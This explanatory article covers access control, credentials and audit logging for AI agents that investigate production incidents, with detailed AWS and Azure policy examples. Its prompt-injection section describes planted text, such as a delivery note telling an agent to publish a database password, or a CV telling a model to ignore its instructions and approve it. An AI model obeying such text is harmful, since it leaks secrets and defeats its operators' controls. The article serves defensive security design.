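# Permissions and audit trails for an AI agent that investigates incidents across several production systems

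## What an investigating agent reads, and how a system decides what to show it

An investigating agent is a language model that uses tools to read production systems, the machines and software that serve a company's customers, and find the cause of a fault. It may also propose a repair. AWS and Microsoft sell such agents, and some companies build their own. Without one, the engineer on call opens the monitoring charts, logs, deployment history and cloud console one after another and looks for the connection between them. The agent needs access to the same systems. Each system it reads, such as a log platform, a code repository or a cloud account, is a source.

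The sources an agent reads contain evidence about faults, but also passwords, customers' addresses and the work of other teams. A company that connects an agent to them has to decide how much of this the agent can see and how people can later check what it saw.

### The checkout incident

In a hypothetical example, an online shop releases a new version of its checkout service at 13:58. At 14:05 customers start to see errors when they try to pay, and at 14:07 an alert starts the agent.

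The alert gives the name of the service and the share of requests that fail. The agent then reads metrics, the numbers that software reports at regular intervals. They show failed requests rising from 14:05 while traffic stays level, and open database connections rising steadily since 13:58. Logs, the lines of text a program writes as it runs, show that checkout times out waiting for a free database connection. The deployment history shows the release at 13:58, and the code repository shows that the release added a function that opens a connection and never closes it. Requests therefore began to fail only when the free connections ran out, seven minutes after the release.

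The shop runs its services on Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a group of machines called a cluster. In its last two checks, the agent reads the cluster's state to confirm that every copy of checkout runs the new version, and reads the cloud account's configuration to confirm that nobody has lowered the database's connection limit. The agent then proposes a rollback to the version that ran before 13:58, and an engineer carries it out.

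People investigate in much the same order. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter on how its engineers find faults, goes from metrics to logs to the current state of each component, and then to the most recent changes to the system. It also suggests marking deployment times on the error chart. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of research on log analysis with language models, lists similar material as the usual input: logs from several components, sometimes with deployment data, alerts, metrics and a map of service dependencies.

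| Source | What the agent needs | What lies beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert and metrics | Checkout's error rate, traffic and open connections | Sales figures, other teams' services |
| Logs | Checkout's error lines since shortly before 13:58 | Customers' names and delivery addresses |
| Deployment history and repository | The 13:58 release and the code it changed | Other teams' code, keys left in old files |
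| Kubernetes cluster | Version, restarts and events of checkout | Passwords in configuration, other teams' services |
| Cloud account | The database's settings and recent changes to them | The orders in the database, backups, stored passwords |
| Rollback | A ticket in which to propose it | The power to deploy |

Some of the data in the right-hand column is easy to withhold. The agent needs the number of connections to the order database but none of the orders, so the shop gives it no access to the orders. Addresses in logs are harder to withhold. If a developer made checkout write the whole failed order into its error message, the address and the error appear on the same line, and permissions on the log can't separate them. The shop can separate them only by masking, which means replacing values like the address before the agent reads them.

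The agent can't be limited to the source that holds the cause, because nobody knows in advance which source that is. In an undated post on its DevOps Agent, AWS describes a checkout failure with three plausible explanations: a configuration change 20 minutes before the trouble, a slow payment gateway, and a pool of database connections at 94 percent of capacity. The change had affected only the amount of detail in the logs, and the gateway had slowed down after checkout did, which left the pool as the remaining explanation. This is a vendor's illustration and not a measured result, but the logic holds, since the agent could rule out the change and the gateway only by reading about them.

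Habits that serve a human investigator can also give an agent more access than it needs. Google's chapter suggests testing whether a database refuses connections by connecting with the application's own credentials. An agent that did this at the shop would have checkout's access to every order, when a metric for refused connections would usually be enough. The same chapter puts restoring service ahead of finding the cause. In this case, that advice reduces the access the agent needs at first, because the timing of the release may justify a rollback before the agent has read any code.

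In a second post, AWS describes a narrower arrangement for a service that shortens web addresses. The administrator has given the agent read access to the logs, the repository and the database table's metrics. AWS does not list the table's contents. The agent links rejected database writes to a commit (a recorded code change) deployed 47 minutes earlier, and suggests a rollback or more capacity.

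### Identity, credential, role and scope

When a source receives a request from the agent, it must establish who sent the request (authentication) and determine whether that sender may do what the request asks (authorization). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 works, separates the two because they fail in different ways: an agent can present a valid token and still lack authority for the particular request. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, frames authorization as the question of whether this agent may perform this action, on behalf of this party, at this time.

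For an agent, the "who" is a machine identity, an account that belongs to software rather than a person. The software proves its identity to a source by presenting a credential, such as a key or token. Many keys remain valid until someone withdraws them, but short-lived credentials expire automatically, usually within minutes or hours.

The identity gets its permissions through roles. A role is a named set of permissions that an identity can hold or take on temporarily. The scope of a role or credential is the actions and data it allows. Some cloud providers add a session policy, which temporarily limits a role to what both the role and the policy permit.

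Kubernetes is one example. As its *Using RBAC Authorization* explains, an administrator writes a role as a list of object types and verbs, then binds it to a service account, the Kubernetes form of a machine identity. Suppose checkout has its own namespace, a named part of the cluster. The shop's administrator could allow the agent the verbs "get", "list" and "watch" on pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs programs, in that namespace alone. The agent could then read a checkout pod, but Kubernetes would refuse any attempt to delete that pod or to read one in another team's namespace. Kubernetes grants service accounts almost no permissions by default outside its own system namespace, so the agent would have these only because somebody added them.

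Security engineers call the rule behind such a role least privilege: an identity gets only the permissions its task needs. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that the permissions an agent needs depend on its plan as well as its task. The agent could measure the damage at the shop by counting unfinished orders in the order database or by reading the error rate. Counting requires access to the orders, but the investigation can proceed without the count. Zhou and Zhang write the condition for an acceptable plan as A(π) ⊆ G, where A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π requires and G is the set the agent already holds. If G already includes the permissions for an adequate plan, there is no reason to enlarge it for a more intrusive one.

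### One shared key, or an identity for each source

The quickest way to connect an agent is to give it an existing administrator key. At the shop, two engineers, a backup job and the deployment script all share one key to the cloud account. That key also gives access to the other sources, because the cloud account stores the passwords for the log platform, the repository and the cluster. The alternative is to give the agent a separate machine identity in every source, each with its own read-only role.

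Someone who steals the shared key can read or delete the orders, deploy code and collect all the stored passwords. Surapani and colleagues note that a fixed key works for anyone who has it, and that the receiving system cannot tell the intended agent from an intruder. A thief who steals only the agent's credential for the log platform gets checkout's logs, including the addresses in them, but nothing from the cluster or the repository. Separate credentials offer less protection if they are all stored on the machine that runs the agent, since a thief who breaks in there takes them all. In that case, giving the credentials a short lifetime probably protects the shop more than separating them does.

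Suppose the shop suspects at 14:20 that the shared key has leaked. Revoking the key (withdrawing it before it expires) stops the agent, but it also stops the backup job and the script that has to perform the rollback, so people in the middle of an outage will be tempted to wait. With separate identities, an engineer can cut the agent off from the logs alone and leave everything else running. Under either arrangement, as Zhou and Zhang observe of revocation generally, it can block future reads but cannot recall information that someone has already received.

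The difference is just as large in the source log, the record that a source keeps of the requests it received. If an entry at 14:12 shows a read of 3,000 customer records but identifies the reader only by the shared key, the reader could be the agent, the backup job, either engineer or a thief. Network addresses might narrow this down. Surapani and colleagues describe the same difficulty with unregistered agents, which can appear to other systems as only a generic key. South raises it for agents whose actions can't be distinguished from their users' actions, and argues that agents able to act on their own need their own credentials, permissions and audit trails. Delegated access, in which the agent acts with a person's permissions, can cause the same problem unless the record identifies both the agent and the person.

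Separate identities take work to create, review and eventually retire. The Kubernetes documentation lists granting a role to each application's own service account as the most secure arrangement, but notes that narrow grants take more effort to administer than broad ones.

### How an agent differs from a script

Companies gave machine identities to ordinary programs long before language models existed. A script that checks the shop's error rate sends the same query every minute, and an engineer can tell from its code which permissions it needs. An agent decides what to do as it works, based on text that mixes instructions with observations. Zhou and Zhang contrast this with conventional distributed systems, in which code fixes the calls in advance and keeps control logic separate from outside data. When the shop sets the agent's permissions, nobody can know whether the next fault will lead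 to the database, the payment provider or the network. The permissions therefore have to cover all three, and most investigations will leave many of them unused.

An agent also combines what it reads. Suppose the shop's logs contain customer numbers without names, and its support tickets list names beside the same numbers. An engineer might reasonably approve access to each, but together they show who tried to buy what at 14:06. Surapani and colleagues compare this with an old problem in statistical databases, where someone can work out a protected value from a series of queries that each look safe. They list possible remedies, including tracking where data came from, capping the number of queries and asking a person to approve sensitive conclusions, but they regard none of these as settled.

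The text in the logs can also steer the agent. A script that searches for the word "timeout" does the same thing whatever else the logs contain, but an agent decides what to do next based on the surrounding lines, some of which contain words that strangers typed into the shop's web forms.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text placed in data the agent reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiting system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. Security specialists call this form indirect because the candidate has no access to the system and only writes something it will later process.

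The article's title refers to an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a web form. Developers can prevent that attack with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never runs the visitor's input as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because a model predicts what comes next from a single stretch of text, with no built-in division between instructions and data. Training and careful marking of outside text make injection harder, but he thinks it may never be possible to rule it out.

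An attacker could write such a text into the shop's delivery notes field and then place an order that fails. Checkout logs the failed order, including the note. The note, which the agent reads in the log, contains an instruction to copy a database password from the cluster's configuration to the shop's public status page. If the agent can read the configuration and update the page, and it follows the instruction, an anonymous visitor has used both permissions through it.

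Computer scientists call a program in the agent's position a confused deputy, meaning a program with authority that someone without that authority leads it to use. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates code, at the computing company Tymshare. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. A user who had no right to overwrite the billing file named it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler did have that right, and the billing information was lost. In Hardy's analysis, the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and couldn't keep them apart.

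Hardy's answer was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The user would hand over a capability for the output file, and since no user held one for the billing file, the trick would fail. David C doubts that a language model can be fixed this way and calls it an "inherently confusable" deputy. Surapani and colleagues are more hopeful about capabilities, because a component that holds only the references it has received has no unrelated authority for an attacker to exploit, though they found no agent system that applies the idea end to end. The two views may be closer than they look, since capabilities would keep the agent from using the order database if nobody passed it a reference, but would not stop it from misusing the logs it can access.

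David C also passes on a simple rule from an online discussion, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. The rule is close to unusable for an investigating agent, because anyone on the internet can write text into a shop's logs. An agent that followed the rule strictly would lose its access to production as soon as it opened a log. The remaining option is to use controls outside the model to limit what a misled agent could do.

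### Why read-only access is not enough

The usual limit is read-only access, which is worth having because an agent with only read permissions in the cluster cannot delete a database or deploy broken code there, either by mistake or because an attacker prompted it to. AWS partly follows this approach with its agent, which can create tickets and support cases but leaves the repair to the operator.

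An agent can send data out by writing it to a ticket or a chat channel. If another company hosts the model, everything the agent reads also goes to that company. Zhou and Zhang insist that permission to read a document does not include permission to pass it on, and that sending data to a hosted service requires separate authorization. A read-only role in the source system cannot enforce this, because it has no control over the data once the source has answered the query.

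Read access can even give an agent a way to make changes. The built-in "view" role in Kubernetes allows its holder to read most objects in a namespace but not Secrets, the objects meant for passwords and keys. Secrets are excluded because they give access to service accounts' credentials, and anyone who reads those can act as any service account in the namespace, including accounts with permission to make changes. The exclusion does not protect a password that a developer has typed into an ordinary configuration object.

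Any arrangement for an investigating agent therefore has to be judged by what the agent could reach, what it took in, and what somebody could prove afterwards. The agent's reach covers every permission it held, including those it never used, and any it could gain by reading someone else's credential. What it took in is all the data that arrived in the model's input, whether or not the agent repeated it. The evidence comes from the source logs and from the agent journal, which is the agent-side record of its steps, tool calls, results and proposals. David C recommends recording tool calls and possibly the model's full input and output, and watching for failed calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts.

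An arrangement can pass one test and fail another. Suppose the shop's agent used the shared key but never touched the order database. It could still have reached every order, and if the source log showed a read of customer records at 14:12 under the administrator's name, the shop could not prove from that log that the agent wasn't responsible. If the agent had its own identities and no permission for the order database, it could not have made that read, and the log would show who did. But it would still have read the delivery addresses in checkout's error lines.

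## AWS DevOps Agent: a role for each cloud account and limits above it

Large companies that use AWS usually divide their systems among several accounts, for example for production, networking and tests, so that a mistake in one does less damage in the others. The cause of a fault may be in any of these accounts, so AWS DevOps Agent has a separate role in each account it reads. AWS sets further limits above those roles.

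### The Agent Space and its accounts

A customer first creates an Agent Space, which holds the agent's settings, the list of AWS accounts it can read, its connections to outside tools and its past investigations. The account that contains the Agent Space is the primary account, and any others the customer adds are secondary. The agent takes on one role in each account. Another role lets engineers open the findings in a web app.

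Suppose the shop creates an Agent Space for checkout in an operations account (111111111111). Checkout, its logs and the order database run in a production account (222222222222). The operations account is then primary, and the production account is secondary.

AWS calls the Agent Space the product's primary security boundary, although all the Agent Spaces in an account share some connections to outside tools. According to *Deploying AWS DevOps Agent in Multi-Account Enterprise Environments*, an AWS re:Post article by an AWS account manager, any investigation can use every account in its Agent Space. If the shop added its payroll account to the same Agent Space, an agent investigating a checkout alert could also read payroll's settings. The article recommends one Agent Space for each service, or for a few closely connected services, and separate ones for production and test systems.

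### Who can take on a role

Two documents govern an AWS role. The permission policy lists what the role's holder may do, and the trust policy lists who may take the role on. The shop's role in the production account could have this trust policy:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "sts:AssumeRole",
    "Principal": { "Service": "aidevops.amazonaws.com" },
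    "Condition": {
      "StringEquals": {
        "aws:SourceAccount": "111111111111",
        "aws:SourceArn": "arn:aws:aidevops:eu-west-1:111111111111:agentspace/checkout"
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

The "Principal" line names the DevOps Agent service, and "sts:AssumeRole" is the request to take on the role. Every customer uses the same service, so these two lines alone would let it take on the role for any of them. A stranger could create an Agent Space in their own account, enter the name of the shop's role, and have the service read the shop's production account for them. The service would then be a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

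The two conditions prevent this. The first requires the request to come from the shop's operations account, and the second requires it to come from one particular Agent Space, identified by its ARN (Amazon Resource Name, a resource's full name in AWS). AWS describes such conditions as confused-deputy protection.

Some roles have looser trust policies. In AWS's *Migrating from public preview to general availability*, the trust policy for the primary account's role ends in "agentspace/*", which lets any Agent Space in the same account and Region (one of the geographic areas in which AWS runs data centres) use the role. *AWS DevOps Agentのマルチアカウント構成をTerraformでデプロイしてみた* (2026), a walkthrough from the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod, restricts the secondary role to one Agent Space. Its code leaves both roles in the primary account open to any, although its text describes them as limited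 to Classmethod's own Agent Space. The asterisk makes no difference to a company with a single Agent Space. But if the shop created a second one in the operations account for its warehouse, the warehouse's agent could use checkout's primary role, so the shop should replace the asterisk with the exact name of checkout's Agent Space.

Classmethod also checked that the secondary role worked by asking the agent about a small program in the secondary account. The agent used 33 tools and returned the correct name, settings and role. It found two runs in the previous 24 hours, which matched the tester's count. The tester did not try to reach the role from a different Agent Space, which the trust policy is supposed to prevent.

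If several Agent Spaces read the same account, each needs its own role there. According to the re:Post article, AWS's sample code always gives the secondary role the same name, so if a second team runs the sample in a shared account, it overwrites the first team's trust policy and the first team's agent loses access.

When the agent needs to read the production account, the service requests permission to assume the role. If the trust policy allows it, AWS issues short-lived credentials for that session, so the shop never has to create a permanent key for the agent that could leak. Stolen session credentials would still work until they expire. Removing the agent from the trust policy prevents new sessions but doesn't end existing ones. An engineer can block those too by adding a deny-all statement to the role's permission policy, which AWS checks at every request.

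### A permission policy for the checkout incident

In the production account, the agent needs metrics, checkout's logs, the database's settings and a list of recent changes. Leaving aside the Kubernetes cluster, which has its own permissions, the shop could write this policy:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "MetricsSettingsAndChanges",
      "Effect": "Allow",
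      "Action": [
        "cloudwatch:GetMetricData",
        "rds:DescribeDBInstances",
        "rds:DescribeDBParameters",
        "cloudtrail:LookupEvents"
      ],
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": { "aws:RequestedRegion": "eu-west-1" }
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "CheckoutLogsOnly",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "logs:FilterLogEvents",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:logs:eu-west-1:222222222222:log-group:/shop/checkout:*"
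    }
  ]
}
```

"Version" is the edition of the policy language, and each "Sid" is only a label. "Effect" specifies that the statement allows an action. AWS refuses any action that no statement allows, so the policy excludes the orders without mentioning them.

The first action reads metrics from CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, including the error rate and the number of open database connections. The next two read settings from RDS, AWS's service for relational databases, including the connection limit. The fourth searches CloudTrail, the source log of an AWS account, for recent changes. None of these actions logs in to the database or returns order records.

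The asterisk after "Resource" means every resource, and the condition below it restricts the statement to one Region. The statement is still broader than the shop would like, because permission to read metrics covers the whole account, including any sales figures the shop publishes as metrics, and the search for changes covers every team's work. The second statement is narrower because it names a single log group. The agent can't open another team's logs, but it still receives the delivery addresses in checkout's error lines.

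A policy this short may be too narrow. The agent might try to list the log groups before opening one, or request the same log lines through a different call, such as "logs:StartQuery", and AWS would refuse both. The shop would have to run the agent on an old incident, see which calls fail, and decide which to add to the policy.

AWS's guidance from December 2025 also shows how to restrict a role by service, Region, resource name pattern, or tag, which is a label that a customer attaches to a resource. The policy in the tag example allows "ec2:DescribeInstances", the call that lists virtual machines, only if the machine has the tag "Environment" with the value "production". AWS writes that this limits the agent to production machines.

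The example probably doesn't work. The call requests a list rather than a particular machine, and EC2, AWS's virtual machine service, has generally not supported permissions on individual machines for such calls. The request then carries no tag for AWS to compare. AWS treats a "StringEquals" condition on a missing value as unmet, so the statement allows nothing and the agent can't list any machines, including those in production. This exposes no data, but the agent could miss that half of checkout's machines have stopped. An administrator can test the policy by making the call under the role. If AWS refuses it even though tagged machines exist, a separate account for production would provide the separation intended by the tag.

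### The limit that AWS adds

When the service takes on a customer's role, it attaches a session policy, which AWS (2026) calls a permission guardrail in the agent's user guide. If R is the set of permissions in the role and G the set in the guardrail, the agent's effective permissions are those in both:

E = R ∩ G

The guardrail includes the agent's default read permissions and some optional ones, which a customer turns on by adding them to the role. It doesn't include permission to terminate a virtual machine, delete a database item or write a file to storage, so the agent couldn't do any of these things even if the shop attached an administrator's policy to the role by mistake.

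A customer should not rely on the guardrail to limit a broad role, though, because AWS can enlarge the guardrail. In May 2026, the user guide's sample policy included "logs:GetLogEvents", which was then in neither the default permissions nor the extras, so the line had no effect for anyone who copied it. Takayama (2026), who writes for Classmethod's engineering blog, reports in *I investigated the IAM permissions of DevOps Agent as of July 2026* that AWS added it to the defaults on 24 June. (IAM, or Identity and Access Management, is AWS's permission system.) From then on, the line would have worked without any change by the customer.

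More sensitive permissions can become active in the same way. The re:Post article gives "dynamodb:GetItem" as an example of a call that the guardrail blocks. This call reads items from DynamoDB, an AWS database service where a company may well keep customer records. By 31 July, Takayama found it among the extras. If a role already contained the permission, it would have become active without anyone deciding to activate it.

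Customers with many accounts often add a service control policy, which applies to whole accounts and overrides the roles in them. A common one blocks requests outside certain Regions, so the agent can't investigate elsewhere. The re:Post article suggests exempting every role whose name starts with "DevOpsAgentRole-", but anyone who can create roles in those accounts could use that prefix to escape the Region limit. Exempting only the agent's exact role would avoid this problem.

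The guardrail also covers only the sessions that the service opens with the customer's role. Customers can connect the agent to their own server through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect a model to outside tools and data. The article recommends this as a workaround for blocked permissions, because the server runs under its own role without that session policy. The shop could build a server that returns only the number of unfinished orders. But if the server accepted any database query from the agent and its role could read every order, the shop would restore the access that the guardrail blocks.

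### A policy that changes after the customer attaches it

Many customers will use a ready-made policy instead of writing one. AWS's is called AIDevOpsAgentAccessPolicy and covers more than a hundred services. AWS maintains the text, which is why it calls this a managed policy. Takayama's list of its versions shows how quickly it changed in 2026:

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | 26 March | First version |
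| v2 | 23 April | More database performance data, service quotas |
| v3 | 7 May | All read calls for cost data |
| v4 | 11 May | None |
| v5 | 1 June | Security findings, resources affected by AWS's own faults |
| v6 | 6 June | More of the agent's stored material, resilience reports |
| v7 | 24 June | Log events, user lists, results of commands run on servers; write actions moved to a separate block |
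| v8 | 26 June | Certificates, billing exports, 14 permissions for the Glue data catalogue |
| v9 | 2 July | Glue tables and partitions, dedicated network connections |

The last two revisions removed nothing. Version 9 was still the newest when Takayama checked on 31 July.

A customer who attached the policy on 26 March and never looked at it again had version 9 on 2 July. AWS checks a policy's default version each time someone makes a request, according to *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), its reference page for another managed policy. An update therefore reaches every role with the policy attached, without the customer having to approve it. The permissions have grown since April, so a security review from that month is out of date.

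One change also shifted a decision from the customer to AWS. In May, customers had to switch on permission to inspect Direct Connect, AWS's dedicated network lines. AWS added that permission to the default policy in version 9. Descriptions of network lines are fairly harmless, but AWS could add other optional permissions to the default policy in the same way.

The shop could avoid unexpected changes by using its own policy, but it would miss additions that might help the agent. It could also keep the managed policy and add statements that deny particular actions, since a denial in AWS overrides any permission, including one that AWS adds later. The second approach takes less work but protects only against permissions that somebody thought to deny. In either case, an administrator can check for changes by comparing versions of the managed policy, because AWS keeps the older ones.

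### A read that needed a write

Takayama's tests with Athena show how hard it can be to tell which permissions a read requires. Athena runs database queries over files in S3, AWS's file storage service. It uses a catalogue called Glue to look up how those files form tables.

In June 2026, Takayama gave the agent permission to run Athena queries, which AWS treats as an extra permission. The agent could submit a query, but the guardrail blocked it from reading the database and table descriptions in Glue, including which columns each table had, so it got no result.

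Takayama repeated the test in July, after versions 8 and 9 had added the Glue permissions. The agent's task was to count the events in a table of CloudTrail records. To rule out missing permissions in the role, Takayama attached AWS's AdministratorAccess policy. The agent found the database and the table, submitted the query and checked on its progress 24 times. Athena ran the query for about 68.5 seconds and scanned about 6.25 GB of data. The query then failed because Athena saves query results to S3 and AWS denied the write.

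The role allowed the write, so the guardrail almost certainly stopped it. This is evidence that AWS enforces the limit even on an administrator's role. The blocked write also shows a weakness of classifying permissions as read or write by their names. Counting events doesn't change the table, but something must write a file before the agent can receive the count.

AWS could solve this by allowing writes to one storage location that holds only query results. The permission would be small, but a misled agent could use it to put data where other people might read it. Takayama doubts that AWS will add the permission and suggests running queries in the agent's sandbox, a newer feature. The shop has a simpler option for numbers it knows it will need. A scheduled job could count the unfinished orders every minute and publish the total as a metric, which the agent could read without access to Athena,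 the files or the orders.

### Read permissions that return secrets

The re:Post article recommends giving each Agent Space access to shared network and log accounts, and argues that this raises no security concern because the agent's role is read-only. The managed policy doesn't fully support that argument. Several of its read permissions can return passwords or customer data, and the extras add more:

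| Permission | Status | What the answer can contain |
|---|---|---|
| lambda:GetFunctionConfiguration | Default | A program's environment variables, which may include passwords |
| ssm:GetParameters | Default | Stored settings, including encrypted ones if the caller can use the key |
| states:GetExecutionHistory | Default | The data passed between steps of a workflow, such as an order |
| ssm:GetCommandInvocation | Default since v7 | The output of commands run on servers |
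| s3:GetObject | Extra | Files, including exports and backups |
| dynamodb:GetItem, Query and Scan | Extra by 31 July | Items from database tables |
| secretsmanager:GetSecretValue | Blocked | Passwords kept in Secrets Manager |

The first row involves Lambda, AWS's service for running small programs on demand. Suppose the shop sends payment reminders with a Lambda program, and its developer put the password for the order database in an environment variable, a setting that the program reads when it starts. An agent investigating late reminders has a good reason to read the program's configuration, because a low time limit could be the cause. That configuration also contains the password. The guardrail stops the agent from reading the password in Secrets Manager, AWS's store for passwords and other credentials, but doesn't protect a copy that a developer has left somewhere else.

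Denying that one call would not be enough, because the default policy also allows "lambda:List*", which covers a call that returns the configurations of many programs at once. Denying both calls would also hide the time limits. Moving the password into Secrets Manager takes more work, but the agent can still find the fault.

Parameter Store, part of AWS's Systems Manager, holds settings that programs look up by name. It can encrypt a value, and a caller can ask for the decrypted text. If the shop used its own encryption key, the agent would need an additional permission, "kms:Decrypt". With the default AWS key, anyone in the account who is allowed to read the parameter can generally decrypt it. A shop that uses the default key should test whether the agent's session can obtain a password in clear text.

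Whether AWS makes a permission a default or an extra isn't a reliable guide to its sensitivity here. At the end of July, "ssm:GetParameter", which fetches one value, was an extra. But "ssm:GetParameters", which fetches several at once, was in the default policy in May, and Takayama's list shows no later removal. The shop could deny both calls for all parameters except the few that hold checkout's settings.

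S3 and DynamoDB allow more precise permissions. AWS's example for "s3:GetObject" names a single bucket, the S3 term for a top-level folder. The shop could give the agent access to a bucket of deployment records but not the one with nightly copies of the order database. Granting the permission for every bucket would let the agent read the orders even without access to the database itself. AWS doesn't filter personal data from the agent's summaries, so any that the agent finds may appear there.

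### Changes that an engineer approves

Until August 2026, the agent could propose a repair but not carry it out. In June AWS still listed this limit among its protections against prompt injection. On 25 August AWS released "directed actions", which let the agent change resources in a customer's account after an engineer approves. They are unavailable until the customer registers a separate role for them and then enables them.

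The managed policy for the new role is very broad. The first version, which AWS published in June, allowed ten named actions, such as changing a database's settings or updating a service. The second version, from 19 August, allows every action in every AWS service except nine groups that concern accounts, identities and credentials, and it still allows a few harmless calls from those groups. Customers who had attached the first version received the second automatically.

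AWS treats this role as an upper bound on the agent's permissions. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, describes how a proposal becomes a change. The agent proposes an operation on specific resources and pauses. According to the *ApprovalAction* page of AWS's API reference, it resumes when it receives an answer of approved or rejected. If the engineer approves, AWS issues temporary credentials with a session policy for that operation on those resources. The session policy can include only actions on AWS's list of supported actions.

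The agent will not perform some operations even when its role allows them and an engineer approves. It will not delete resources, because AWS wants people to do that with their own credentials. It will not change permissions boundaries, which limit what a role can do, because it could then loosen its own. It also will not start a program under another role, because the program might have permissions that the agent lacks.

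Let R again be the role's permissions, L the supported list and D the operations that the agent always refuses. For an approved operation a, the session policy S contains only a if a is in L and not in D, and is otherwise empty. The effective permissions are R ∩ S. Takayama tested two repairs that show how this works:

| Repair | In the role? | On the supported list? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore a deleted firewall rule | Yes | No | Refused |
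| Restore a missing network route | Yes | Yes | Carried out after approval |

For the first test, Takayama deleted the firewall rule that let an application connect to its database. The agent investigated and proposed a repair plan that included restoring the rule. The role allowed the agent to do this, but AWS's list did not include the action. S was therefore empty, which made R ∩ S empty regardless of the engineer's opinion of the plan.

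In the second test, an application had lost its connection through a NAT gateway, which lets machines on a private network reach the internet. The plan was to add a route, an action on the list. The agent asked for approval, Takayama gave it, and the application recovered. If Takayama had used a role without permission to add routes, R ∩ S would again have been empty and the approved repair would have failed.

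The tests used two demonstration faults, and the person who caused them also judged the repairs. They show that the layers can block one change and allow another, but not how well an engineer would judge a proposal during an outage. An approval limits the agent to a particular operation but doesn't ensure that the operation is wise, and text planted in a log could lead the agent to propose a plausible but harmful one.

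A customer can reduce that risk by replacing the managed policy with its own. If the only change the shop wants the agent to make is enlarging the order database when connections run short, the role needs "rds:ModifyDBInstance" on that one database, assuming AWS supports the action. The same call can also reset the database administrator's password, so the engineer has to read the details of the request as well as its name.

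### How narrow the role should be

AWS recommends least privilege but warns that an agent with too little access may miss causes in supporting systems. Its list of what to include covers networks, databases, storage, computing, monitoring, and the permission system itself.

The warning is reasonable. If checkout's failures at 14:05 came from a deleted route in a separate network account, and the release at 13:58 was harmless, an agent that can read only the production account would see timeouts, a healthy database and a release seven minutes earlier. It would probably blame the release. The shop would roll back, the errors would continue, and the engineers would have lost time because the agent had too little access to rule out the release.

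The re:Post article argues instead that a smaller Agent Space gives more accurate results because the agent has less to search through. Neither claim comes with measurements. The security case for narrow roles doesn't depend on accuracy, since a misled agent can still use only the permissions it has.

The article's own designs can easily bring back broad access. It recommends separate Agent Spaces for different business units but adds the central log account to nearly all of them, and its sample permission allows an agent to read every log group there. That account holds the CloudTrail records of the whole organisation, so a business unit's agent could follow the activity of every other unit, even though it has no role in their accounts.

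The shop can reduce the conflict by treating settings and contents differently. The agent could have wide access to descriptions of networks, databases and recent changes, because any of these might explain a fault, and narrow access to log lines, stored parameters, files and database items. In the deleted-route example, it needs the network account's route tables but no packets, passwords or orders. Lambda's environment variables are an awkward exception because they are contents that the agent receives along with the settings.

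Alongside its conclusion, the agent should also list the requests that AWS refused. AWS's map of the application can't replace this list, because it may show resources that the agent has no permission to read and omit others that it can read. If the agent blamed the release but also reported that AWS had refused it access to the network account's routes, an engineer could check the routes before rolling back.

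## Azure SRE Agent: its own identity, and the use of a person's permissions

Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's counterpart to AWS DevOps Agent, is named after site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running. Like the AWS agent, it investigates under its own machine identity. When that identity lacks a permission, the agent can ask to temporarily use an administrator's own permissions.

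Suppose the shop ran checkout on Azure. Azure divides a company's systems into subscriptions, which are roughly like AWS accounts, and each subscription into resource groups. The shop keeps checkout, its logs and the order database in one resource group, and the warehouse team's services in another group in the same subscription.

### A machine identity without a stored key

Azure creates a managed identity with each agent, which is a machine identity whose credentials Azure keeps and renews, so the shop has no key to store or leak. The agent gets a token from Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, and sends it with its requests. Azure looks up the identity's roles when a request arrives, so if the shop removes a role, the agent usually loses that access within minutes, even if its token hasn't expired.

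The managed identity covers only some of the systems outside Azure's own resources. According to Microsoft's *Agent Identity*, the agent can use it for Azure DevOps, a service for code and deployments, but the GitHub connection depends on a person's sign-in. To send email or post in Microsoft Teams, the agent combines the managed identity with the credentials of whoever set up the connection. If that person left the company and lost their account, the agent would probably be unable to send these messages.

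### What the Reader level allows

During setup, the customer selects the resource groups that the agent will investigate and one of two permission levels. Microsoft's *Agent Permissions* recommends the Reader level for diagnosis alone. The Privileged level adds roles that can change the types of resource in those groups, such as Container App Contributor if the shop runs programs in Azure Container Apps. Both levels include these four roles:

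| Role | Where it applies | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Chosen resource groups | View resources and their settings |
| Log Analytics Reader | Chosen resource groups | Search logs |
| Monitoring Reader | Chosen resource groups | Read metrics |
| Monitoring Contributor | Whole subscription | Acknowledge and close alerts, change monitoring settings |

The Reader level isn't strictly read-only, because it includes the Monitoring Contributor role. Microsoft assigns this role so that the agent can close the alerts it has dealt with, but the role also covers the warehouse's alerts. Azure's general definition of the role also lets its holder read monitoring data throughout the subscription and change the diagnostic settings that determine where a resource sends its logs. An agent that followed an instruction planted in a log might close the alert about a break-in, or stop the order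 database from sending its source log to storage, unless an approval rule prevented it.

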